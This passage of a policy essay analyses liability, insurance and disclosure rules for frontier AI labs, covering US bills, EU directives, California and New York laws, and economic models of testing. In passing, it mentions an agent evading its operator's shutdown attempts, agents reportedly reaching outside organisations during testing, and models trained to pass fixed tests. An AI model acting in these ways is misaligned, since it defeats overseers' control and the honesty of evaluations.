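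How much risk a release adds also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose five labs publish equally dangerous models one after another. The first release adds a great deal of risk and the other four add almost none, because attackers can already use the first model. If every lab expects another to publish anyway, none has much reason to hold back. Bommasani and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using closed models and older technologies as the baseline. Buytaert would also count "other tools people can already access", which includes earlier open models.

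Buytaert wants governments to block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, though he believed one eventually would be. The lab is best placed to produce such evidence before release, but it has little reason to look for it if a bad result could stop publication.

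## The case for making developers pay for harm

Advocates of developer liability point out that a lab has more reason to look for dangers in a model if it will have to pay for the ones it misses. The lab decides whether to release the model, profits from the release, and knows more about the model than the people who might be injured by it. If those people bear the losses, the lab can profit from a release that does more harm than good. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Senator Dick Durbin predicts that letting victims sue will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

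Advocates also accept that liability would prevent some releases. They would rather a lab not release a model if it would do so only because others will pay for the damage. That conclusion holds only if the harm outweighs what people outside the lab gain from the release.

### Giving a model away

Developers of open models often point out that they give their work away. Choi thinks many people therefore assume that open source is automatically immune from liability, and he traces the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine. From the late nineteenth century, many American states barred patients from suing charitable hospitals. Judges worried that damages would use up money donated for the sick and that lawsuits would deter donors.

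In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected charities' immunity from liability in the case of a nurse injured by a swinging door at Georgetown's hospital. Judge Wiley Rutledge observed that charities could buy insurance and that nobody had shown they fared worse in states that held them liable. Most states abolished the immunity over the following decades, though some kept limits on damages.

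Defenders of open weights predict that liability will end a practice that benefits the public, much as those earlier judges predicted for charitable hospitals. The hospitals survived liability, but they employed the people who caused the injuries, and their accidents were common enough for insurers to price. A lab that publishes weights has no control over the people who use them, and its worst possible accident has no precedent.

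Choi argues only that public benefits do not excuse a donor from taking due care, which is the standard of negligence. A reader can therefore accept his view and still oppose strict liability for open models.

A careless lab could sometimes be liable even if a criminal did the harm. American courts sometimes hold people and businesses liable for crimes they foreseeably made easier. A hotel that fails to fix the lock on a guest's room, for example, may be liable if an intruder attacks the guest. Labs know that some users will modify an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. They may find it much harder to foresee what a particular user then does with the model.

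### Charging for disasters through smaller accidents

Besides strict liability, Weil proposes a remedy for disasters so large that no lab could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in 2027, he proposes letting courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. The award would depend on the size of the risk the lab had taken and would not require proof of malice.

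In simplified form, the calculation is:

punitive damages = expected harm the lab could never pay for ÷ chance of a smaller accident

The hypothetical lab with $2 billion in assets expects to pay only $20 million of the $80 million in expected harm from a possible $8 billion disaster. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller attack that exploits the same weakness and does $10 million of damage. If a court would add $600 million in punitive damages after the smaller attack, the lab's expected payments rise by $60 million. The lab then faces roughly the full cost of the risk, and hosting the model becomes the better choice.

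The lab could also reduce the expected award by fixing the weakness. Weil wants awards to be largest when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice would not qualify, but harm from an agent that evades its operator's attempts to shut it down might.

Under the proposal, a jury must estimate the chance of something that has not happened. If its estimate is ten times too high, so are the damages, and a lab that expects such errors may hold back a model worth releasing. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be lawful, and the award in this example is 60 times. The method also works only if a smaller accident comes first and someone traces it to the lab. It may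 work for accidents with hosted models, which leave records on the developer's servers. It is less promising for a biological attack with an altered open model, where the first known incident could be the catastrophe itself.

### Open, private and in-house models in American law

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can cover carelessness in publication, in granting a customer access, or in experiments inside the company. Product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, so it fits some of these situations badly.

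A developer that releases open weights for free may still be liable, because American product liability law can cover free goods that a business distributes to promote its other sales. A chip maker that publishes a model to increase demand for its chips is therefore more exposed to claims than a university that publishes one for research. The claimant would also have to persuade the court that a file of weights is a product, a term courts have traditionally reserved for physical objects.

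Product liability may also not cover hosted models, because the lab looks more like a provider of services than a seller of goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida still let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Private access for a few corporate customers is less like an ordinary consumer sale, and internal use involves no distribution at all. If an in-house model breaks into another company's computers, or thieves steal the weights, the victim will probably have to rely on negligence.

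Ramakrishnan also criticises product liability for focusing on consumers' interests. A model that helps a criminal write an effective computer virus does what its user expects, but the virus harms other people. A legal test based on users' expectations therefore does not address the danger.

He proposes two changes to negligence law. The first concerns losses that are only financial or emotional, which negligence law often doesn't compensate. He would allow claims for them when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If an AI agent defrauded a small business, for example, the owner could sue even though nobody was physically injured.

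The second change would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a lab. Under the "malfunction doctrine" in product law, a buyer whose new car's brakes fail may not need to identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a jury hear a negligence case without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

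This second change could affect hosted and open models unequally. Under the existing doctrine, the buyer of the car usually has to rule out later tampering. A victim could do this fairly easily for a hosted model, because its developer controls every copy, but it may be impossible for an open model that an unknown person has fine-tuned. The reform would therefore put more pressure on labs that host their models than on labs that publish them, unless courts treated making a model easy to alter as careless.

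### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress proposed several liability laws in the autumn of 2026, but none had passed by early December. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of Democratic plans before the November elections, though two of the main liability proposals also have Republican sponsors.

The broadest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. It would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external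 deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

Two other proposals focus on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by agents and includes criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

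An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI in general. Durbin and Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Congress in 2025. According to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, it would create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, among other grounds. The bill also covers "deployers", businesses that use a developer's system.

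In the table, "probably" and "doubtful" mark conclusions that follow from a bill's reported scope.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Altered weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Developers | Unintended actions by their models against third parties | Depends on whether an altered copy still counts as the developer's model | Testing rules cover it; liability probably does too |
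| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause | Depends on whether an altered agent is still the developer's | Probably, if an in-house agent harms an outsider |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking incidents | Whoever runs the altered agent is probably liable as its operator | Probably, since the lab operates its own agents |
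| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from defective AI products | A deployer may be liable for unauthorised changes | Doubtful, because nobody has supplied a product |

The three proposals from 2026 impose liability for what a model does, so a lab probably could not escape it by keeping the model in-house. This matters for the objection that labs will withhold their models, because extending liability to internal use can remove a reason to withhold. Suppose the hypothetical lab has a more dangerous model, with expected harm of $55 million even when the lab hosts it with safeguards. Hosting is then worth $35 million to a lab that pays for all the harm. Internal use earns $40 million and does $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth $30 million if the law covers it and $40 million if the law exempts it. The lab therefore hosts the model if the law covers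 both uses, but keeps it in-house if internal use is exempt.

The AI LEAD Act could affect which open models businesses adopt. Stone notes that a deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital that uses a model from a large American company could pass a claim on to that company. If the hospital used weights from an anonymous group or a bankrupt start-up, it would have to defend the claim itself. Some hospitals would presumably pay more for the large company's model.

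The treatment of "unauthorised" changes may also cause trouble, because an open licence normally authorises users to change the model. A lab might try to protect itself with a licence that forbids removing safeguards. Criminals would ignore the licence, but the clause could help the lab argue that it never approved what they did.

Other proposals rely on a duty of care. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a narrower duty. Under that proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block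 some releases, subject to appeal in federal court.

Penalties for disobeying the government could matter more to a lab than damages. Under a July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, a developer that violated an emergency order to restrict a model would have faced fines of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). At the maximum fine, 12 days of a single violation would cancel the hypothetical lab's $120 million gain from publishing.

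### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

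The directive helps claimants who cannot find out how a complex product works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or personal data. A company that loses millions to hackers therefore cannot claim, although a patient injured when hackers disabled a hospital's equipment might be able to.

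The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model for free is probably exempt. If a manufacturer builds that model into a commercial medical device, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects.

Liability is less clear when a company publishes weights for free but earns money from cloud services or chips. A claimant could argue that the release is part of the company's business. Many popular models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as free and open-source software. A publisher might respond that weights are only information, which the directive's preamble excludes from what counts as a product, giving the source code of software as an example. Courts will have to decide whether weights, which a computer can run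 as a working model, also count as information.

Changes after release also complicate liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is legally treated as its manufacturer. The original developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from a change within its control. A lab that hosts a model controls every update, so it remains responsible for new defects. Publishing the weights gives up much of that control, which may reduce the lab's later liability. However, a claimant could argue that an open licence amounts to consent to modification, and the directive treats changes a manufacturer consents to as within its control.

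The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims for losses outside product liability, such as discrimination by a recruitment system. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

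Pressure for a new proposal grew in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission was looking into incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told her that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient. The Product Liability Directive may cover some in-house use, because a product can enter service when a business first uses it in the EU. A test on a server in California would probably not qualify, even if it harmed someone in Europe.

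### Designs that leave room for release

Critics who say that labs would withhold their models could mean that a lab would host a model instead of publishing its weights, or that it would keep the model in-house. Liability can easily cause the first result, which advocates often want. Only a much larger threat of liability would cause the second. In the original worked example, even a lab that pays for all the harm would keep the model in-house only if the expected harm from hosting it with safeguards were above $60 million, five times the figure assumed.

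Labs may still choose even open release under a reasonable-care defence if good precautions exist. The lab in the earlier example could filter its training data for $10 million. If the law treats a filtered release as careful, the lab can publish and keep $110 million, compared with $90 million from careful hosting and $80 million from the same filtered release under strict liability. It will pay for the filtering once it expects to bear more than an eighth of the harm from a careless release. However, people injured despite the filtering receive nothing from the lab.

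The defence also depends on who judges what was reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI objected that a bill excusing developers who reasonably but wrongly concluded that a model lacked dangerous capabilities would rely too heavily on the labs' own assessments. The institute would hold developers liable even if nobody could prove that a specific danger was foreseeable. The EU directive is more lenient. By default, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove this defence. The difference could decide many cases, because models sometimes have dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect.

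Limits on liability for modified models respond more directly to labs' fear of paying for harm caused by other people's changes. Under California's SB 1047, someone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would not have become its developer, so the original lab would have kept its duties. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that sum, and the original lab would have been responsible for guarding against it. By contrast, a rule that ended a lab's responsibility after any modification would excuse it from the most predictable kind of misuse.

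It might be better to hold the lab liable only for harm from modifications it could foresee. The lab would be liable if an attacker removed the model's refusals, but not if an attacker taught it secret research about a virus. In the worked example, safeguarded hosting is worth $78 million under full liability, so the lab will publish the model if the law leaves it responsible for less than $42 million of the $80 million in expected harm. It would therefore host the model if foreseeable modifications accounted for $50 million of that harm, and publish it if they accounted for $30 million. This limit protects open releases whose main dangers come from unusual modifications much more than those that become dangerous as soon as someone removes the refusals.

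Compulsory insurance most affects labs that could not pay for a disaster. If the lab with $2 billion had to buy full cover at a price equal to the expected harm, its premium would be $80 million for publishing and $12 million for safeguarded hosting, and it would choose hosting. But the rule could also stop a nonprofit from releasing a model that would benefit society overall. Suppose a research group would gain $1 million from publishing a model that brings other people $50 million in benefits and causes $5 million in expected harm. The group could not afford the $5 million premium. Legislators could avoid this by exempting less capable models or subsidising research groups' premiums.

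An insurance requirement can also act as a ban if no insurer will offer cover. The American nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor's operator now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. A similar pool would give AI labs a financial interest in one another's safety, but it would have few members. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, while the United States has more than 90 reactors. A liability limit well below the cost of the worst disaster would also give labs a reason to ignore part of the risk again.

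A safe harbour gives a lab more certainty than a general duty of care, because the lab knows in advance what it has to do. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and engineers use their products. PYMNTS reports that developers would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model and its limits. As introduced, the bill would still allow state claims against developers over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and use outside professional work.

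This bill would probably make labs more willing to supply medical or legal tools. It would do little for a lab worried about criminals using altered weights, because it doesn't cover that misuse. If Congress extended the same terms to all harm, the hypothetical lab would publish a model card and then release its weights without safeguards, much as it would with no liability. To improve safety, the conditions would have to require measures that reduce harm, such as filtering the training data and testing the model with its refusals removed.

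One frontier developer's plan supports liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology, which assessed the plan, calls this liability the hardest part to define. A narrower safe harbour could protect a lab only against dangers it had tested for and reported, leaving it fully liable for any it had not disclosed. This would depend on labs searching hard for dangers and reporting them honestly, and Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of lawsuits discourages both. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more research on combining different approaches to liability.

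## Disclosure rules and whether they make labs test less or say less

Supporters think legislators should start with disclosure laws, because these leave labs free to release models as they like, and add liability or bans later if the published facts show a need. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

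Disclosure is a small burden for a large lab if it only has to describe tests it has already run. Customers can use the results to compare models, and researchers can check them. Judges may also use safety plans from several labs to see which precautions are common.

A lab can report only what it knows, and it decides how thoroughly to test its models. A lab that fears a bad result could skip the test, or run it and leave the result out of its reports. It could also keep the model in-house, where fewer duties apply. Skipping the test may do the most damage, because then even the lab's own engineers don't learn of the danger.

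### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and govern in-house use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any outside evaluations.

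Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain these reports, or the summaries of in-house risk assessments, through public records requests, according to a digest of the law on CalMatters, a California news site. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators also added an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

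A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives the lab a reason to write it vaguely, because a promise to carry out "appropriate evaluations" is harder to break than a promise to run a named test before every release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by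 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's financial services department can write further rules. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, with some extra requirements (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

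| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same threshold | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
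| Exemption for open models | None | None | From technical documents only, and not for models with systemic risk |

The European exemption requires a free and open-source licence, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict who may use a model. Meta's Llama licence would probably not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Developers with a suitable licence must still publish the training-data summary.

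Congress may replace the state laws. A draft House bill from June 2026 would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

The American penalties are too small to change how a lab releases a model. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer with the heaviest duties. In the worked example, a lab that expected no liability gained $20 million more from publishing weights than from hosting, so it would publish them even if it had to pay the fine several times. A European fine could matter much more, since 3% of turnover is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue.

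Disclosure could still change the decision indirectly, by helping victims prove their claims. The hypothetical lab hosts its model instead of publishing the weights when it expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm. If published test results raised that share from 30% to 45%, the lab would switch to hosting, even though the disclosure law doesn't restrict open weights.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

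Economists once had a good argument that buyers would not need a disclosure law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers with good products will reveal their quality, which forces nearly everyone else to do the same, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five products differ only in the harm they can be expected to do to a buyer, which is $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. If all the sellers keep quiet, buyers assume the average, $30. The seller of the safest product then gains by proving that its figure is $10. That raises the average among the silent sellers to $35, so the seller at $20 discloses too, and then the seller at $30. In the end only the seller of the most dangerous product stays silent, and buyers can infer that its figure is $50.

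The argument requires that every seller knows its product's risk and can prove it, and that buyers know this. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) instead assume that a firm must pay for a test to learn its product's risk. Buyers then cannot tell whether a silent firm got bad results or never tested, so firms with bad results can hide them by staying silent.

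That possibility makes testing more attractive, because a firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one. A duty to disclose removes the second option. Suppose a lab's model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The lab will earn $16 million if customers know the model is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous and $9 million if they believe nobody has tested it. (These invented figures fit Polinsky and Shavell's model with a straight-line demand curve.)

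If the law requires disclosure, a lab that tests earns either $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million. A lab that does not test earns $9 million, so the test is worth $1 million to the lab.

Now suppose labs have no duty to disclose test results, and two-thirds of similar labs test. Half of those get bad results and hide them, so half of all silent labs know their model is dangerous. Customers become wary of silence, and a silent lab earns only $6.25 million. A lab that tests has an even chance of earning $16 million or $6.25 million, an average of about $11.1 million, so the test is worth almost $4.9 million. A lab will pay $3 million for the test only if it can legally hide the result.

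Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society can be better off with or without a duty to disclose. The duty means customers learn about every danger that labs find, instead of hearing only the good news, but it also leads labs to look less hard for dangers. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple test for which effect is larger.

The duty also has to be enforceable. If customers trust that every tested lab has disclosed, a lab that hides a bad result earns $9 million, the same as an untested lab, instead of the $4 million it would earn by disclosing. A single $1 million fine would not deter the lab, even if the state were certain to catch it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out what a firm knows, through subpoenas and testimony under oath.

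This result holds under negligence, but under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers who know they will be compensated no longer care about the product's risk, and the firm has to pay for the harm whether or not it discloses. The firm therefore has a reason to learn the risk so it can set the right price.

Frontier AI differs from the unravelling model because the people at greatest risk are often not the customers. A bank's coding assistant works just as well if the same AI model can help a stranger make a pathogen. The bank will hardly pay more for a clean biology test, so unravelling puts little pressure on the lab to disclose the result. A bad result may also lose the lab few sales, so the lab is more likely to fear regulators, bad publicity and lawsuits.

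The fear of lawsuits could discourage testing more than Polinsky and Shavell predict. They assume that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns the risk. But a lab can test a finished model and then decide whether to release it, and a report showing that the lab knew of a danger would be useful evidence for a victim. If courts blamed labs as much for failing to look for a danger as for knowing about it, avoiding tests would no longer protect them.

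### What drug companies did

The best evidence on these effects comes from medicine. A 2007 law requires American drug companies to register most trials beyond the earliest phase in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to report results for approved drugs. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines 142 trials that supported the approval of 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs between 2005 and 2014. The law covered the 41 later trials. Companies registered 64% of the earlier trials and all of the later ones, and the share with results in the database rose from 10% to 100%. Companies were about 1.5 times as likely to publish an earlier trial in a journal if its result was positive, but they published all of the later trials.

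This shows that a mandate can make companies disclose more, but not whether it makes them test less, because every drug in the sample had completed its trials and won approval. American law also requires companies to test a new drug before selling it, so they could not have skipped the tests and still sold it. No American law requires comparable tests of an AI model.

A larger study found that drug companies did start fewer projects after the law. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed industry drug projects from 2002 to 2012, with 24,608 yearly observations. After the law, companies were about 5% more likely to suspend a project. Academics had already begun disclosing their trials because medical journals required registration from the mid-2000s, so the 2007 law revealed more new information about diseases that mainly companies studied. Suspensions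 rose more and new projects fell more for those diseases, which helps separate the law's effect from other changes.

Companies were probably reacting to what they learned from rivals' failures, although the result looks like the testing problem that Polinsky and Shavell describe. Fear of disclosure should have affected companies developing drugs for either group of diseases, because they all had to disclose their own results. Those researching the industry-dominated diseases had more to learn from rivals' failures. Companies new to a disease, which had the least experience of their own, also reacted more strongly than others working on it.

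This change both helped and hurt patients. Serious side effects became less frequent among drugs from the more affected companies, but the number of active projects also grew more slowly. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* reports more complaints about side effects and more recalls after the law, which seems to conflict with the drop in serious side effects. But complaints and recalls can rise because doctors and patients are better informed, even if the drugs are no more dangerous.

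In 2017 regulators broadened and clarified the reporting rules. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that drug companies then reported 75% of unsuccessful mid-stage trials within two years, up from 60%. Reporting of successful trials rose less, from 85% to 92%, so the companies had evidently been hiding failures more than successes.

Drug development also slowed. The median mid-stage trial took about 900 days after the change, up from 700. Companies had followed nearly 70% of early-stage trials with another trial within a year, but afterwards they did so for fewer than half. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from their rivals' results. They compare trials before and after 2017 without a control group, so rising costs or new trial methods could explain part of the delay. But they also found that after the rule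 changed, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when results from several related trials were due.

AI labs would probably have less reason than drug companies to wait for rivals' test results. A drug company can learn from a rival's failed trial that a similar drug may not work, but an AI lab can learn little from a rival's biology test about how to build a better chatbot. Disclosing training methods could have a larger effect, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on safety.

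Drug companies and researchers still often fail to report trial results. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the American drug regulator, estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the database. It had sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders to comply voluntarily. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research in which sponsors avoided the deadline by leaving finished trials marked as "ongoing".

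Published reports are not always reliable. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared database entries with journal articles for late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017. They found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials they checked. A regulator that checks only whether a lab has filed its report would miss such errors.

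### What AI companies chose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what AI developers disclose when few laws require it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, safety tests and the use of their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's fell by 37 points and OpenAI's fell by 14.

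Much of this movement may come from changes in method. For the 2024 edition, companies submitted reports that disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company. In 2025, only 7 of the 23 companies contacted sent reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers also made the questions harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged.

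Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but did not disclose these figures in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

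The pattern fits the idea that companies disclose what their customers ask about. IBM scored 95, and the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand details before they sign a contract. Five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

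The 2025 results also weaken the claim that developers who publish their models' weights are more open in general. These developers still scored higher on average, at roughly 50 against 35 for developers of closed models, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were far more influential, averaged 30.

The index does not yet show what disclosure laws achieve, because the researchers scored models that were current in May 2025, before the European duties began and California passed SB 53. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, but that may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

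### Training data and the copyright suits

What labs disclose about training data is a more direct test of whether fear of lawsuits makes them say less. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, from February 2023, listed every main source of training data and its share of the mix. Books made up 4.5%, and one of the collections the paper named was Books3, which contained pirated copies of about 200,000 books. On 7 July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement. Their complaint cited the paper's description of Books3 as evidence.

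Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper described the model's training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without data from Meta's own products. The Llama 3 paper of July 2024 gave the proportions of general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages, but again did not list the sources.

Meta stopped naming its sources after the authors sued, but the lawsuit may not be the reason, because Meta had already trained Llama 2 and presumably written most of the paper by then. It could still have anticipated the claim, since artists and Getty Images had sued Stability AI early in 2023. Competition is another possible reason. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's training data and size in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

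Meta disclosed less about its training data for Llama 2 than for the first Llama, but made the weights easier to get. Meta had officially offered the first Llama's weights only to approved researchers, for non-commercial use. Almost anyone could download Llama 2, and most companies could use it commercially. The threat of copyright suits did not stop Meta from releasing open weights, though it may have made the accompanying paper less informative.

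The authors suing Meta used their powers to demand evidence, and despite the secrecy, the case soon revealed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a large pirate library. In June 2025 the judge nevertheless ruled for Meta on its use of the books for training, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors.

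The training-data summary that the EU requires from labs partly removes the advantage of secrecy, because it must name the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. It does not have to list individual works, so an author may still have to sue to find out whether a lab used a particular book.

### Trading disclosure for protection

The RISE Act, Senator Lummis's bill on professional AI tools, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their model cards and design specifications. Developers could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if they explained why. A later version of the bill would also require them to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version of the model or discovering a significant failure.

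The 30-day rule would discourage labs from hiding failures, because a lab that hid one could lose its liability protection. But the obligation to disclose starts only when the lab discovers the failure, so a lab that stops testing after release has nothing to disclose and keeps its protection. Congress could close this gap by also making regular testing a condition of protection.

Offering labs liability protection in exchange for disclosure would appeal most to labs that expect large claims, which may be the labs with the most dangerous products. Disclosure can still help professionals protect themselves. For example, a doctor who reads that a model often gets children's doses wrong can check them by hand. But a model card does not help the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the model.

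### Making labs look

Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the state could also make firms run the right tests. Regulators rarely know enough to choose those tests well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Fixed tests for AI would go out of date much faster, and a lab could train its model to pass them.

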